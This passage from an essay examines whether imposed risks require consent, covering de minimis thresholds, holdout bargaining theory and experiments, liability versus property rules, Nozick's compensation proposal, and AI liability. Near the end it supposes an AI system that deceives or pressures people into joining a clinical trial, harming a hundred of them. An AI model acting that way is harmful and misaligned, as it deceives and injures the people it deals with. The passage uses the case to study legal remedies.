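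But applying the threshold to a person's total risk makes it much less useful against the veto. To keep the total from 10,000 equal sources below one in a million, each would have to stay below one in ten billion. Smith's toaster, with its one chance in billions, would probably be too dangerous to use without the neighbour's consent. Alternatively, somebody could give each person a budget of risk and divide it among factories and drivers. That might work, but someone would then have to choose which activities may go ahead, because the threshold would no longer settle it.

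### One small risk to everyone

Suppose that a single activity imposes a one-in-a-million risk of death on each of the world's 8 billion people. The expected number of deaths is 8,000. If the risks are independent, the actual number will almost certainly lie between 7,700 and 8,300. If instead the activity will kill either everyone or no one, the expected number is still 8,000, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies.

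Each person faces the same probability of the same harm in both cases, so no threshold on individual probability or expected harm can distinguish them. A limit on the expected total cannot distinguish them either. Telling them apart requires looking at how the deaths are distributed across the possible outcomes.

It is unclear which case gives people the stronger complaint. In the independent case, it is practically certain that thousands of people will die, and whoever imposes the risk knows this in advance. In the correlated case, probably nobody will die, but if anyone does, everyone does, and there are no later generations. Someone who cares only about the expected number of deaths must be indifferent between the two cases, which is hard to accept.

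Hansson would treat the correlated case separately because the usual argument for minimising expected deaths relies on chance levelling out over many decisions. If seat belts reduce expected road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, about a hundred more people will actually survive each year. Chance does not level out in the same way when the choice is between a 0.001 probability of an accident that kills fifty people and a 0.1 probability of one that kills one, at least if the choice arises only once. Grouping many decisions together helps, but Hansson thinks that some dangers, such as nuclear war, could not level out even across all the decisions people ever made.

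A threshold must also account for how many people are at risk when the risks are independent. In Sobel's example, releasing a carcinogen with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing each person who inhales it is very different if a billion people inhale it instead of one. A fixed individual threshold gives the billion people no more protection than the one, whereas McCarthy would add up their rights.

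### Should anyone ignore a small risk?

Philosophers also disagree about whether it is ever rational to ignore a risk because it is small. Lundgren and Stefánsson describe a 2002 article in which Martin Peterson rejected three ways of setting the threshold. An exact number is arbitrary, since nobody can explain why one should ignore a lifetime risk of 1.0 in a million but not 1.00001 in a million. A threshold based on detectability fails because of Hansson's three chemicals. One based on the level at which a risk occurs in nature fails because natural things, such as the radioactive gas radon, can be dangerous. Peterson instead kept a vague threshold. People may be unsure about one in a million, but he thought nobody doubts that one in a trillion is negligible.

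Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that even this depends on the number of people. In a world of 10^20 people, a one-in-a-trillion risk to each would mean 100 million expected deaths. But if the threshold varies with the population, someone has to decide which population to count. If a chemical gives each of a country's ten million people a one-in-a-million chance of death, the country should expect ten deaths. But if a thousand districts, each with 10,000 people, assess the chemical separately, every district finds only a 1 percent chance that anyone there will die, and might reasonably ignore it. Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that the assessment would have to cover the whole population, over time and together with other chemicals, which is more than any real regulator could manage.

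I think this asks too much of regulators. They can multiply a risk by the national population without forecasting every future chemical. But the example shows that splitting a decision among small districts can hide deaths that everyone agrees matter. Two risk analysts, Aven and Seif, defended the principle as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice". Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) replied to them in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*.

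Their other objection uses an example in which a committee must choose between two playground paints that are alike except that one can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the committee ignores that risk, it has no reason to prefer the safer paint. The example also counts against using a threshold to rule out objections. A parent who asks for the other paint is asking for a change that burdens no one, and it would be odd to tell her that her child's risk is too small to mention.

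Adler reviews the main families of moral theory, including rights-based theories, and finds that a fully rational official would not use a de minimis threshold under any of them. His example is a chemical that kills only people with a rare mutation. One form also greatly improves their health while they live, and the other does nothing for them. A threshold would excuse a polluter who released either form, although releasing the useless one is plainly worse. Adler allows that real officials have limited time and attention, so some thresholds may be justified as shortcuts, but he thinks nobody has yet worked out which ones. On this view, a company could reasonably use a threshold to decide when to stop seeking consent, but that would not show that the people it never asked had no claim.

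Smith thinks ignoring small risks can be more than a shortcut. Suppose a stranger threatens to start a nuclear war unless you give him your wallet. If the war would kill several billion people, even a one-in-a-billion chance that he can start it amounts to several expected deaths, so on a strict calculation you should hand the wallet over. Similarly, if the strength of an objection depends on expected harm, a resident could block almost any project by naming a sufficiently terrible disaster, however far-fetched. Graduated rights would not prevent this, but a cutoff on probability would.

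But a probability cutoff also allows the million-chambered revolver, so Smith proposes ignoring outcomes that would be abnormal, meaning they would need a special explanation. If a drive to the shops kills someone, the brakes must have failed or a pedestrian must have run into the road. If the revolver fires, no special explanation is needed, because the bullet had to be in some chamber. The proposal also handles the asbestos case, since finding asbestos of either colour is exactly as abnormal as finding the less abnormal colour.

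Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, object that the playground problem remains and that some abnormal dangers are severe or cheap to prevent. Extreme radon levels in a building, for instance, are abnormal and more dangerous than ordinary levels. Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, answers that abnormality depends on the evidence. High radon would need explaining if the materials had passed a thorough test, but not if one knew only that the average level was low. For the paints, he suggests counting small risks when two options would otherwise tie. This would favor the safer paint if both cost the same, but not if the safer one cost even slightly more.

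Accumulated risks are harder to handle if the test for ignoring a risk is whether it would cause harm only through an abnormal event. Suppose a person lives among 10,000 sources of risk, each of which would kill them only through a strange mishap. Under this test, one may ignore all 10,000, even though together they give the person a 1 percent chance of dying each year.

### Which vetoes would remain?

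A threshold removes the silliest-looking vetoes, such as stopping a neighbour from making toast or throwing a stick for a dog. It helps less with roads. The risk from one car passing one house is far below any limit that regulators use, but traffic kills more than one person in a million each year even in countries with very safe roads. If the threshold applies to each journey, no resident can object to any amount of traffic, but if it applies to traffic as a whole, one resident can still close the roads.

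The same difficulty arises with a nuclear power station that just meets the American safety goal. Its average neighbour faces a risk from accidents of one in two million a year, which is within a yearly limit of one in a million. Over a lifetime, her risk is about 35 in a million, well above a lifetime limit of one in a million. Whether she has a veto therefore depends on whether the limit is set per year or per lifetime, and it is hard to see why that choice should matter so much morally.

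If a risk is treated as de minimis, or too small to need consent, the person exposed to it loses her veto even if her objection was never about the size of the risk. This could happen to opponents of mobile phone masts, since Lundgren and Stefánsson mention the electromagnetic fields of phones as a possible de minimis case. The neighbours of a chemical plant, who may face much larger risks, would keep their vetoes, and any one of them could still stop the plant, however much it benefited everyone else.

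## Why can holdouts block projects that would benefit everyone?

A veto would do little damage if people could simply buy one another's agreement, because it would then stop only bad projects. Suppose a chemical plant would earn its owner $10 million, and its only neighbour would put up with the fumes for $50,000. The owner could pay her $100,000 and both would be better off. If she would accept no less than $11 million, the harm to her would exceed the owner's gain, and perhaps the plant should not run.

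This hope comes from the economist Ronald Coase. According to Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, Coase suggested that if bargaining costs are negligible, people can reach the efficient outcome by arranging payments among themselves. An outcome is efficient if no change would help the winners enough for them to compensate the losers and still gain. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, point out that the condition about costs requires everyone to have perfect knowledge and nothing to hinder the negotiations. It is then true almost by definition that people will keep making deals until no further deal could help one person without hurting another.

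Real bargainers do not know what terms the others would accept, so they cannot easily tell a sincere refusal from a strategic one. A refusal is sincere if the person would rather have no project than accept the terms on offer, and strategic if she would accept those terms rather than lose the deal but refuses in the hope of better ones. If the neighbour turns down $40,000, she is sincere, because that sum would not make up for the fumes. If she would accept $100,000 but turns it down because she thinks the owner will go to $1 million, she is a holdout bargaining over the plant's profits.

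### The thousand owners of Guidacres

Calabresi and Melamed illustrate the holdout problem with an imaginary tract of land called Guidacres, which has 1,000 owners with one parcel each. Every owner values her parcel at $8,000, or $8 million in all. The 100,000 citizens of a neighbouring town would be willing to pay an average of $100 each to turn the tract into a park, or $10 million in all. If the town paid $9,000 a parcel, every owner would gain $1,000 and the citizens would gain $1 million in total.

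Suppose nobody may take a parcel without its owner's agreement. Each owner knows that the town cannot have its park without her, and she can guess that it would pay more than $8,000. If the other 999 owners accepted $8,000 each, the town could pay her as much as $2,008,000 without being worse off. But the other owners can reason the same way, so each has a reason to hide what her land is worth to her. If half of them ask for $12,500 and the rest for $8,000, the total comes to $10.25 million, which is more than the $10 million the park is worth to the town, and the park isn't built. Everyone is then worse off than if all the owners had accepted $9,000.

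The buyers can also prevent the sale. Calabresi and Melamed imagine that the owners are all relatives, who agree at a family banquet to sell for $8 million. The town still has to raise the money. A citizen who would pay $100 for the park may claim that it is worth only $50 to her, or nothing, hoping that her neighbours will make up the difference. If enough citizens do this, the town won't raise enough to buy the land.

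Even when bargaining succeeds, it can use up most of the gain. In one version of the story, keeping non-payers out of the park costs $1 million, and persuading the owners to be honest takes $500,000 in advertising and cocktail parties. The park goes ahead, but only $500,000 of the $2 million gain is left.

An owner named Taney says that his parcel is worth $12,000 to him, though his neighbours have sold identical parcels for $10,000. He may be holding out for a higher price, or he may be telling the truth because he is sentimentally attached to the land. Calabresi and Melamed admit that nobody can be sure. If only Taney feels this way, the park is still efficient. If all 1,000 owners do, their land is worth $12 million to them and the town should leave it alone. An official who hears all 1,000 ask for $12,000 each can't tell whether they are blocking a good project or rightly refusing a bad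 one.

Requiring consent to risk makes these difficulties worse because there are many more people to bargain with. Calabresi and Melamed observe that if people had to agree beforehand to the chance of an accident, anyone whose activities might injure others would have to negotiate with all of them for the right to "knock off an arm or a leg". These negotiations would often be prohibitively expensive, even if nobody bluffed.

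### Why bargaining fails in a large town

In a large group, no procedure can do well enough at getting people like the owners of Guidacres to be honest. Rob (1989), in *Pollution claim settlements under private information*, and Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved this assuming that everyone must agree, that only you know how much a project would help or harm you, and that nobody can infer anything about your neighbour's gain or loss from yours. Mailath and Postlewaite show that, under very mild further conditions, the probability that the group approves an efficient project goes to zero as the group grows.

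Suppose that a plant would earn 0.6 for each resident of a town, and that each resident has a 50% chance of suffering a harm worth 1 from its fumes. The average harm is 0.5, so the plant would produce a net gain of 0.1 per resident. If the owner knew which residents the fumes would harm, the owner could pay each of them 1 and still make a profit.

But only the residents know whether the fumes harm them, so the owner has to ask. A harmed resident will not agree for less than 1. An unharmed resident can collect the same amount by claiming to be harmed, so she will tell the truth only if she gets at least as much for doing so. The owner therefore has to pay every resident 1, but the plant earns only 0.6 per resident.

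The owner might try to discourage false claims by promising to cancel the plant if too many people say that they are harmed. An unharmed resident who lied would then risk losing her payment. To see how far this could help, let *P* be the overall probability that the plant goes ahead, and let *p* be the probability that it goes ahead when a particular resident claims harm. A harmed resident must expect to receive at least *p*, to make up for a harm of 1 that she suffers with probability *p*. An unharmed resident must expect at least *p* as well, because she could get that much by lying. The average payment is therefore at least *p*, while the plant's average earnings are 0.6*P* per head. The owner can break even only if

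*p* ≤ 0.6*P*.

When one resident claims harm, the plant's chances must fall to 60 percent or less of what they are overall. This is possible in a hamlet, where one claim could change the decision. In a town of 10,000, a single claim almost never changes it, so the condition can hold only if the plant already has hardly any chance.

The chance that the plant gets built falls quickly as the number of residents grows. With ten residents, the fumes do so little harm that the plant is worth building about 83 percent of the time, but even under the best possible scheme it would get built only about 24 percent of the time. With a hundred residents, the plant is worth building about 98 percent of the time but would get built only about once in 15,000 times. Even these figures assume that the owner can sometimes lose money, as long as the owner breaks even on average.

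In the earlier calculation of the odds that a whole town agrees, people could only say yes or no. Here the owner may offer them any payments the plant can support, and unanimity still fails. Mailath and Postlewaite give an example in which everyone knows that the project is efficient and the probability of agreement still goes to zero. In the two-type example, the project fails even though no one is being stubborn. Every resident would accept a payment of 1, but the people who would have accepted nothing also ask for 1, which makes the plant unaffordable.

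### When one person's harm is evidence about another's

Pesendorfer doubts that people's gains and losses are usually independent. For example, when scientists found that chlorofluorocarbons damage the ozone layer, the news probably shifted many people's opinions of the emitting plants in the same direction. If harms are linked, a mediator who has heard from everyone else can partly predict what the last resident will say, which weakens the resident's bargaining position.

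Pesendorfer's cheapest scheme pays the people who claim harm only if every resident claims it. A harmed resident thinks this more likely than an unharmed one does, because her own harm is a sign that the fumes are bad for others too. Suppose a town has a hundred residents, and the number harmed is equally likely to be anything from zero to a hundred. A harmed resident should then think there is about a 2 percent chance that all the others are harmed, while an unharmed resident should put the chance at about 0.02 percent. A payment large enough to win a harmed resident's agreement therefore gives an unharmed one very little reason to lie. As the town grows, the temptation to lie vanishes, and the plant can go ahead whenever it is efficient.

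This restores efficiency, but it seems a weak form of consent. If the plant again earns 0.6 per head, it should run when at most sixty of the hundred residents are harmed. Under Pesendorfer's formula, each resident would receive about 18 if all hundred claimed harm, but the plant would then not run, so the money would go to people who breathe no fumes. If forty are harmed, the plant runs and those forty breathe the fumes without compensation. The lottery they accepted was fair ex ante, judged by their prospects before anyone knew the outcome, but ex post it leaves them worse off.

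Somebody must also be able to pay the prize, which would be about 1,800 in a town where the plant could never earn more than 60. Pesendorfer thinks a government could usually absorb such losses. He also finds that even if the plant's earnings must cover the payments in every outcome, the probability of building stays above zero in a large town. So the theorems of Rob and of Mailath and Postlewaite depend heavily on the assumption of independence, though avoiding their conclusions requires people to accept very odd contracts.

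### Who holds the right to begin with?

Bargaining can also fail if the firm has the right to pollute and the residents have no veto, as Neeman (1999) explains in *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*. The residents would then have to pay the firm to cut back. Those who suffer most should contribute most, so each resident has a reason to understate how much the pollution bothers her and let her neighbours pay. In a large town, one person's contribution hardly affects whether they raise enough money. The firm may therefore go on polluting even when the residents would gain more from clean air than the firm would lose.

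Residents exaggerate their harm when they hold the right and understate it when the firm does, so Neeman looks for a division of rights that balances the two temptations. For example, the firm might be allowed to run its factory at up to half of full production without asking anyone, while any resident could stop it from going higher. A resident doesn't know whether she will end up accepting money for more pollution or paying for less, so she has less to gain from exaggerating or understating her harm.

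Neeman shows that such a division can produce the efficient outcome through voluntary bargaining, but the range of divisions that work may be narrow. In an example with fifteen residents, it works if the firm's share of the right is between 0.531 and 0.538 of full production. After a modest change in how harm and profit vary with the level of production, no division works.

Where voluntary bargaining fails, Neeman proposes compulsory arbitration, and measures the coercion involved by how much worse a person expects to do than her rights guarantee. Under some restrictive assumptions, such as that everyone knows how profitable the firm is, the residents need no coercion, and the coercion of the firm shrinks exponentially as the town grows. But someone who thinks that imposed risks require consent should hesitate over the initial division of rights, because it lets the firm pollute up to its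 share without anyone's permission, even if some residents would have refused any pollution at all.

*Concordance among Holdouts* (Kominers and Weyl, 2010) offers landowners a similar bargain. Kominers and Weyl argue that when a buyer needs every parcel, fully respecting sellers' rights eventually ends all trade as the number of sellers grows. Their alternative divides the profits in shares fixed beforehand and taxes sellers for the costs their decisions impose on others. It protects the owners' rights as a group but only approximately protects the rights of each owner.

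### Holdouts in the laboratory

Theorems about ideal bargainers don't show how often real people hold out. Winn and McCarter (2016) tested this with 150 students in *Who's Holding Out?* In their basic version, a buyer needed two parcels, each worth between 50 and 100 points to its seller. The pair was worth between 100 and 250 points to the buyer, and one parcel alone was worth nothing. The buyer made offers for up to five rounds, and everyone lost 5 percent of their earnings each time a round ended without a deal. Because Winn and McCarter had assigned the values, they could see which refusals were strategic.

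Sellers turned down a profitable offer in only 22.6 percent of cases. Buyers were more often to blame, since 60 percent of their final offers were too low to maximise their own expected profit. A deal was worth making in 32 of the 45 negotiations, and the buyer completed it in 23. In four of the nine failures, neither seller had held out, and both would have sold for a better offer.

Winn and McCarter then let some buyers force a sale, as a government can, and let both sides spend money to influence the price. Strategic refusals fell to 4.3 percent of cases. But participants lost 19.4 percent of the available gains with forced sales and 18.8 percent without them, according to the published version (Winn and McCarter 2017). They spent too much fighting over the price, and buyers sometimes took land that its owners valued more than the buyers did. Giving the buyer a less valuable plot as an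 alternative worked about as well against holdouts, cutting strategic refusals to 6.7 percent without forcing anyone to sell.

Two sellers are far fewer than the landowners in a town. *Land Assembly without Eminent Domain* (DeSantis, McCarter and Winn, 2018) describes an experiment in which four sellers could message each other and delay cost only the buyer. In this version, 48.3 percent of sellers rejected an offer worth more to them than their land, and half of the 24 efficient projects failed. These harsher conditions may partly explain the result. In the earlier experiments the paper reviews, the failure rate averaged 9.8 percent and ranged from zero to 59.4 percent.

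DeSantis and colleagues also tried making each seller name a price at which the buyer could take the land, with a tax meant to discourage exaggeration. Even with the tax, 94.2 percent of sellers named a price above what the land was worth to them. Yet 83.3 percent of the efficient projects went ahead, because most sellers exaggerated too little to wipe out the gains and nobody could prolong the negotiations.

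Experiments on voting isolate the effect of the veto more directly. In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg had groups of three Oxford students divide £20, which shrank by 10 percent whenever a proposal failed. Some groups needed a majority to agree and others needed unanimity. Three people will agree less often than two, but each individual was also more likely to reject an offer under unanimity. A person with a veto can reject an offer and expect a better one, whereas under majority rule the others may leave her out.

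In a second experiment, Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, compared groups of three and seven, using 101 students and a sum that halved after each failure. The share of opening proposals that passed was:

| Group size | Majority rule | Unanimity rule |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 88% | 74% |
| Seven | 75% | 67% |

Unanimity did worse in groups of three and in groups of seven. But under unanimity, the groups of seven passed more than the 41 percent or so of proposals that would have passed if each person had been as likely to accept as in a group of three. However, these students were dividing a prize from which everyone could gain. None of them had to put up with fumes or had a hidden harm to exaggerate.

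Recent theory supports the explanation about acting tough. *Legislative bargaining with private information* (Piazolo and Vanberg, 2024) presents a model in which voting no suggests that a person will accept only a generous offer, which earns her a better offer under unanimity but can get her excluded under majority rule. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) shows that people who can publicly commit themselves to high demands may cause wasteful delays under unanimity even when everyone's interests are known. In that model, letting a proposal pass with one person opposed is enough to remove the delays, because people then compete to be part of the deal.

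Delay can be useful, however. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (2020) reports an experiment in which committees bargained over a sum that could change if they waited. Committees that needed unanimity did at least as well as those that needed a majority, and much better when waiting was likely to be worthwhile. A veto can stop a majority from accepting a poor deal too soon, which matters when the proposal is for a plant that may run for forty years.

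### What is wrong with holding out?

This is a strong practical argument against giving everyone a veto. It is a weaker moral argument than it looks, because the theorems concern projects that would leave everyone better off after suitable payments. Suppose a mother would not accept the plant's risk to her child for any sum. If we count her loss as she does, the winners cannot compensate her, so the plant is not efficient and her veto does not block a project that would benefit everyone. To justify overruling her, we would have to show that other people's gains justify making her worse off, which the theorems do not do.

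Efficiency also depends on what people can afford. Calabresi and Melamed note that the amount someone would pay for quiet may depend on their wealth. For the same reason, poor residents may accept fumes for a sum that rich residents would reject, so the efficient place for a chemical plant will often be beside poor residents. A poor resident who refuses may be acting inefficiently without doing anything wrong.

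The holdout has a weaker case. A right to refuse is supposed to protect her from a risk she does not think worth bearing, but she already has an offer that she thinks makes it worth bearing. She is using the right to get a larger share of the profits. This is hard to call wicked in itself, since the plant's owner is also trying to keep as much as possible, and in Winn and McCarter's study, buyers did so more often than sellers. But if her bluff fails, the other residents, who never agreed to that gamble, lose their payments as well as the electricity or jobs.

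People seem willing to give up a veto when it burdens them more than it protects them. In *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025) let groups choose their own voting rules. The groups tended toward less restrictive rules when decisions were costly to reach and could do members little harm. This suggests a case for taking the veto away from holdouts who have little at stake, but gives little reason to take it from someone who faces a serious danger.

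The ideal rule would override strategic refusals and respect sincere ones. Outside a laboratory, however, authorities don't know how much each person values her home or safety, and treating everyone who refuses as a holdout harms people whose refusals are sincere. In *Kelo v. New London* (2005), the United States Supreme Court upheld the forced transfer of private land to a developer. Seven families had to leave, and their houses were torn down or moved. Winn and McCarter report that the developer never raised the money for the project and that the land was still an empty field in 2014.

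## Can compensation replace consent?

A holdout has power because the project cannot go ahead without her consent. If the owner of a chemical plant could run it without a neighbour's consent and pay her damages set by a court for the harm from the fumes, she would still have a claim to money but could no longer block the plant.

### Three ways to protect a right

Calabresi and Melamed argue that a state must first decide who holds an entitlement, such as the right to breathe clean air or the right to pollute it, and then choose how to protect that entitlement. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it from the holder at a price she accepts. Under a liability rule, anyone may take or destroy it by paying a price set by a court or other third party, even if the holder would have asked for more. Under a rule of inalienability, the holder may not sell it, at least in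 some circumstances.

The same house can have all three kinds of protection. A neighbour who wants it has to persuade the owner to sell, the government may take it for a public project if it pays compensation, and a sale the owner agrees to while drunk does not count.

An individual veto over risk is a property rule applied to one's own safety. Inalienability is stricter than a veto because it forbids the transfer even if the holder agrees. Calabresi and Melamed give several reasons for making something inalienable. A sale may harm outsiders who are too numerous to organise and pay the seller to refuse. People may want to bind themselves against temptation, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. Or officials may think they know better than the seller what is good for him, which is harder to reconcile with respect for his choices.

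Combining the two possible holders of a right with the first two kinds of protection gives four ways to settle a dispute over pollution:

| Who holds the right | Property rule | Liability rule |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | The factory needs her agreement to pollute | The factory may pollute if it pays her damages |
| Factory | She must buy the factory's agreement to stop | She may stop the factory if she pays it damages |

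"Property Rules and Liability Rules" (Krier and Schwab 1995) describes a 1972 Arizona case in which a developer had built a retirement town closer and closer to a cattle feedlot, until the flies and the smell put off buyers. The court ordered the feedlot to move and the developer to pay for the move, a kind of remedy that lawyers had overlooked. Applied to risk, this would let each resident veto an activity if she paid the cost of stopping it. That would discourage frivolous refusals, but a resident without money would be unable to refuse anything.

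### Why drivers do not have to ask first

Accident law mostly uses a liability rule. A careless driver who breaks a pedestrian's leg owes damages, but drivers don't have to buy pedestrians' permission before setting out. Calabresi and Melamed's explanation is that a driver doesn't know in advance whom he will hit, so if he needed permission first, he would have to bargain with everyone he might hit.

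A thief, by contrast, knows what he is going to take and from whom, and could have made an offer, so the law does not let him settle the matter by paying for what he stole. Calabresi and Melamed say that the punishment must exceed the value of the goods, to stop people from turning property rules into liability rules whenever they like. Polluters fall between the two. A factory often knows whom its smoke will reach, but holdouts may make it impossible to buy everyone's agreement.

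This explains well why courts do not enforce a veto over traffic, but it is incomplete as a moral argument because it depends on how hard it is to ask for consent. If everyone's phone could instantly negotiate with every passing car, the same reasoning would favour giving pedestrians their veto back. Anyone who thinks a pedestrian's refusal should not stop traffic even in that case needs to explain why compensation is enough without consent.

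### Nozick's proposal

Nozick offered a moral version of the liability rule, which Sobel calls "cross and compensate". Under this rule, others may cross the boundary of your body or property without your permission if they compensate you fully, so that you are, by your own lights, no worse off than if they had left you alone. This goes beyond the ordinary idea that a wrongdoer owes damages, because crossing with full compensation isn't a wrong. A factory could plan to send smoke over your garden and, as long as it paid, would not infringe your rights.

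Sobel finds two possible reasons for the "cross and compensate" view in Nozick's book. One is that you have no complaint about a change that leaves you no worse off. The other is that forbidding every small risk would leave people with too little freedom. The view also makes trivial risks easy to put right, since polluters could pay into a general fund instead of paying each affected person separately. But it doesn't let a factory impose an uncompensated loss on one person merely because others gain more.

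One of Nozick's own doubts about the proposal was about who keeps the gains. If a plant is worth $10 million to its owner and the fumes cost the neighbour $50,000, full compensation gives her $50,000 and leaves the owner with the remaining $9.95 million. With a veto, she could have bargained for a share of that gain. Sobel answers that the owner could be required to pay more than the minimum. That seems right, though someone would then have to decide what share was fair.

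Nozick also worried about fear. If people were allowed to break arms as long as they paid compensation, even those whose arms stayed intact would live in dread, and it would be unclear who owed them anything for that. Sobel replies that libertarians cannot treat fear as proof of a right, because they think nobody has a duty to pull you out of a well and don't offer you compensation for your fear of being left there. This reply works against libertarians, but anyone who thinks people are entitled to some security can still count the fear as a harm. The harm is probably large when strangers may break arms deliberately, and small for a familiar risk such as traffic.

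### Sobel's objections

Nozick defined a property right as, at its core, the right to decide what happens to a thing. Sobel argues that if others may decide what happens to your body as long as they pay, then they partly own it. Nozick had made the same complaint against theories that redistribute wealth. He also thought that people have strong rights because they can form plans and live by them. The proposal fits badly with this reason too, because an unwanted crossing can wreck a plan even if the compensation is generous.

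Replacing consent with compensation also fails to remove the veto. Sobel imagines someone like Howard Hughes, the rich recluse who was terrified of contamination. He has no use for more money and would not accept any sum for slightly dirtier air. Since nothing would fully compensate him, nobody may pollute, and one man can again shut down the factories. A court could avoid this only by overriding his own valuation of the harm.

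Setting compensation by the victim's own standards also causes a problem when the victim is poor. Sobel mentions in a note that a desperately poor victim would need less money to be as satisfied as before. Bargaining already tends to place hazardous plants near poor residents, and if compensation replaced consent, the company would not even need their agreement.

Nozick's readers disagree about whether he held this view. Sobel thinks he did, in a limited form, and cites his remark about pollution that the people who benefit should compensate those who bear the costs. But Nozick relied more openly on a narrower principle, which requires people who prohibit a risky activity to compensate anyone the ban puts at a disadvantage. For example, a town that forbids a man with seizures to drive might owe him the cost of taxis. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt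 to Justify the State*, also reads him narrowly, as letting compensation excuse a boundary crossing only in certain cases involving risk.

Nozick needed the narrower principle to explain how a state could arise without violating anyone's rights. He imagined a private protection agency that comes to dominate a region. The agency forbids outsiders to use risky methods of enforcing justice against its clients, and compensates the outsiders by offering them its own services, sometimes at a reduced price.

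Warren thinks this fails even on the narrow reading. Nobody has agreed to the exchange, so no market has set its price, yet Nozick must assume that a just price exists. He must also say that an outsider who understands the offer and turns it down has suffered no violation. The legal theorist Randy Barnett, whom Warren quotes, says that a price makes an exchange permissible, whereas compensation only tries to restore what someone wrongly took. Warren adds that the reduced price would reward people for staying outside the agency. Compensation could therefore bring back the holding out it was supposed to prevent.

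Barnett's distinction is convincing in the case of a mugger who leaves the victim cash as compensation. It is a weaker objection to the view, held by Thomson and Hansson, that a good enough reason can override a right but the person whose right is overridden is still owed something. On that view, a factory's owner has to pay the neighbours for exposing them to fumes, but payment alone does not make the fumes permissible.

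Warren's alternative is to keep rights close to absolute but deny that merely raising the probability of harm crosses a boundary, so that people could use force only against aggressive acts. Careful drivers would then not need everyone's consent. But Warren concedes that this view would not obviously justify a ban on drunk driving or dangerous experiments.

### Paying for the risk or paying for the death

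A company can pay people for exposing them to a risk, or wait and pay for any harm that follows. To price exposure, economists use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount a group of people would together accept for small risks that add up to one expected death. If it is $10 million, a 1 in 100,000 risk of death costs

$10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = $100.

Suppose a factory imposes this risk on each of a town's 100,000 residents. If it pays for exposure, everyone receives $100 and the factory spends $10 million. If it pays for deaths, it owes $10 million to the family of each person it kills. This also costs $10 million on average, but if the risks are independent, there is about a 37 percent chance that nobody dies and the factory pays nothing, and about a 26 percent chance that two or more die and it pays at least $20 million.

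Under the first scheme, all residents receive something while they can enjoy it, though the family of a resident who dies gets no more than anyone else. Under the second, most residents bear the risk without payment, and the person who dies never receives the money. Sobel observes that a billion people might each accept payment for a one-in-a-billion chance of death, while probably no sum would satisfy the one who died. Nozick suggested that people could sell the right to compensation for their death in advance. In the factory town, an investor might give a resident about $100 for a 1 in 100,000 chance of collecting $10 million. She would then have her money early, but a court would still have to set a price on a death she would not have accepted in exchange for money.

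The $10 million figure makes sense only for small risks. Someone who accepts $100 for a 1 in 100,000 chance of death probably wouldn't accept $10 million to die for certain. At the same rate, Hansson's repairman, who has a 0.9 probability of dying in the machine room, would be owed $9 million. Few people would think that paying him this sum would entitle his managers to order him in.

Even for small risks, someone other than the resident estimates the price, so a resident who would have wanted $300 may receive only $100. Krier and Schwab note that people may demand more to give up an entitlement than they would pay to acquire it. If the $10 million figure is based on what people spend on safer cars or smoke alarms, it may therefore be too low for residents who had a right to refuse the risk.

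Paying in advance can also weaken the incentive to be careful. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, gives the example of American nuclear plants, whose fees for government indemnity depended only on their maximum power output, so running a plant more safely did not reduce its fee. An operator who pays for actual harm has a continuing reason to prevent it, provided the operator will be able to pay.

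### When money makes people refuse

Offering compensation can turn a yes into a no, which should not happen if compensation only offsets a burden. The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee found this effect in a 1997 study of Swiss attitudes to a nuclear waste site. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports that in one survey of 305 residents, 50.8 percent were willing to accept the site without payment, but only 24.6 percent with it. In another survey of 206 residents, acceptance fell from 41.0 to 27.4 percent when payment was offered. The amount offered made no difference.

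Frey (1997), in *From the Price to the Crowding Effect*, explains such results by "crowding out", in which a payment reduces people's own motivation to do something. A resident may accept the waste as her share of a national duty but refuse to sell her safety. Alternatively, the offer may have made the site sound more dangerous, or some residents may have been holding out for more. The results also come from a survey, and people may behave differently when real money is involved.

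Still, the result is awkward for anyone who treats payment as a neutral substitute for consent. A town council that offers money out of fairness may lose agreement it already had. Under a liability rule the site would go ahead anyway, and the residents paid for it would include some who would have accepted it without payment but refused once money was offered.

### When the injurer cannot pay

Paying for harm afterwards also fails if the damage exceeds what the injurer owns. Lawyers call such an injurer judgment-proof. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who works on AI liability, considers an AI system that kills a million people. At $10 million a death, the company would owe $10 trillion. Weil argues in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that far smaller damages would bankrupt the company, and that beyond that point it has no financial reason to care how much worse the disaster might be.

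Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, puts the most commercial insurance a single company can buy at about $20 billion, which would cover 2,000 deaths at the same price. Trout judged that the largest technology companies could pay that much but that many AI startups could not. The leading startups have grown enormously since Trout gathered those figures in mid-2025, so the worry now applies mainly to larger disasters. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) discusses spreading whatever the responsible company cannot pay across the rest of the industry. This would increase the compensation available, but careful companies would be paying for harm caused by a careless one.

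Weil's own solution is to make companies pay before the catastrophe, when one of their systems causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. Courts would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victims' own losses, to cover the larger risk. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives or pressures people into joining. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is

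0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion,

so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

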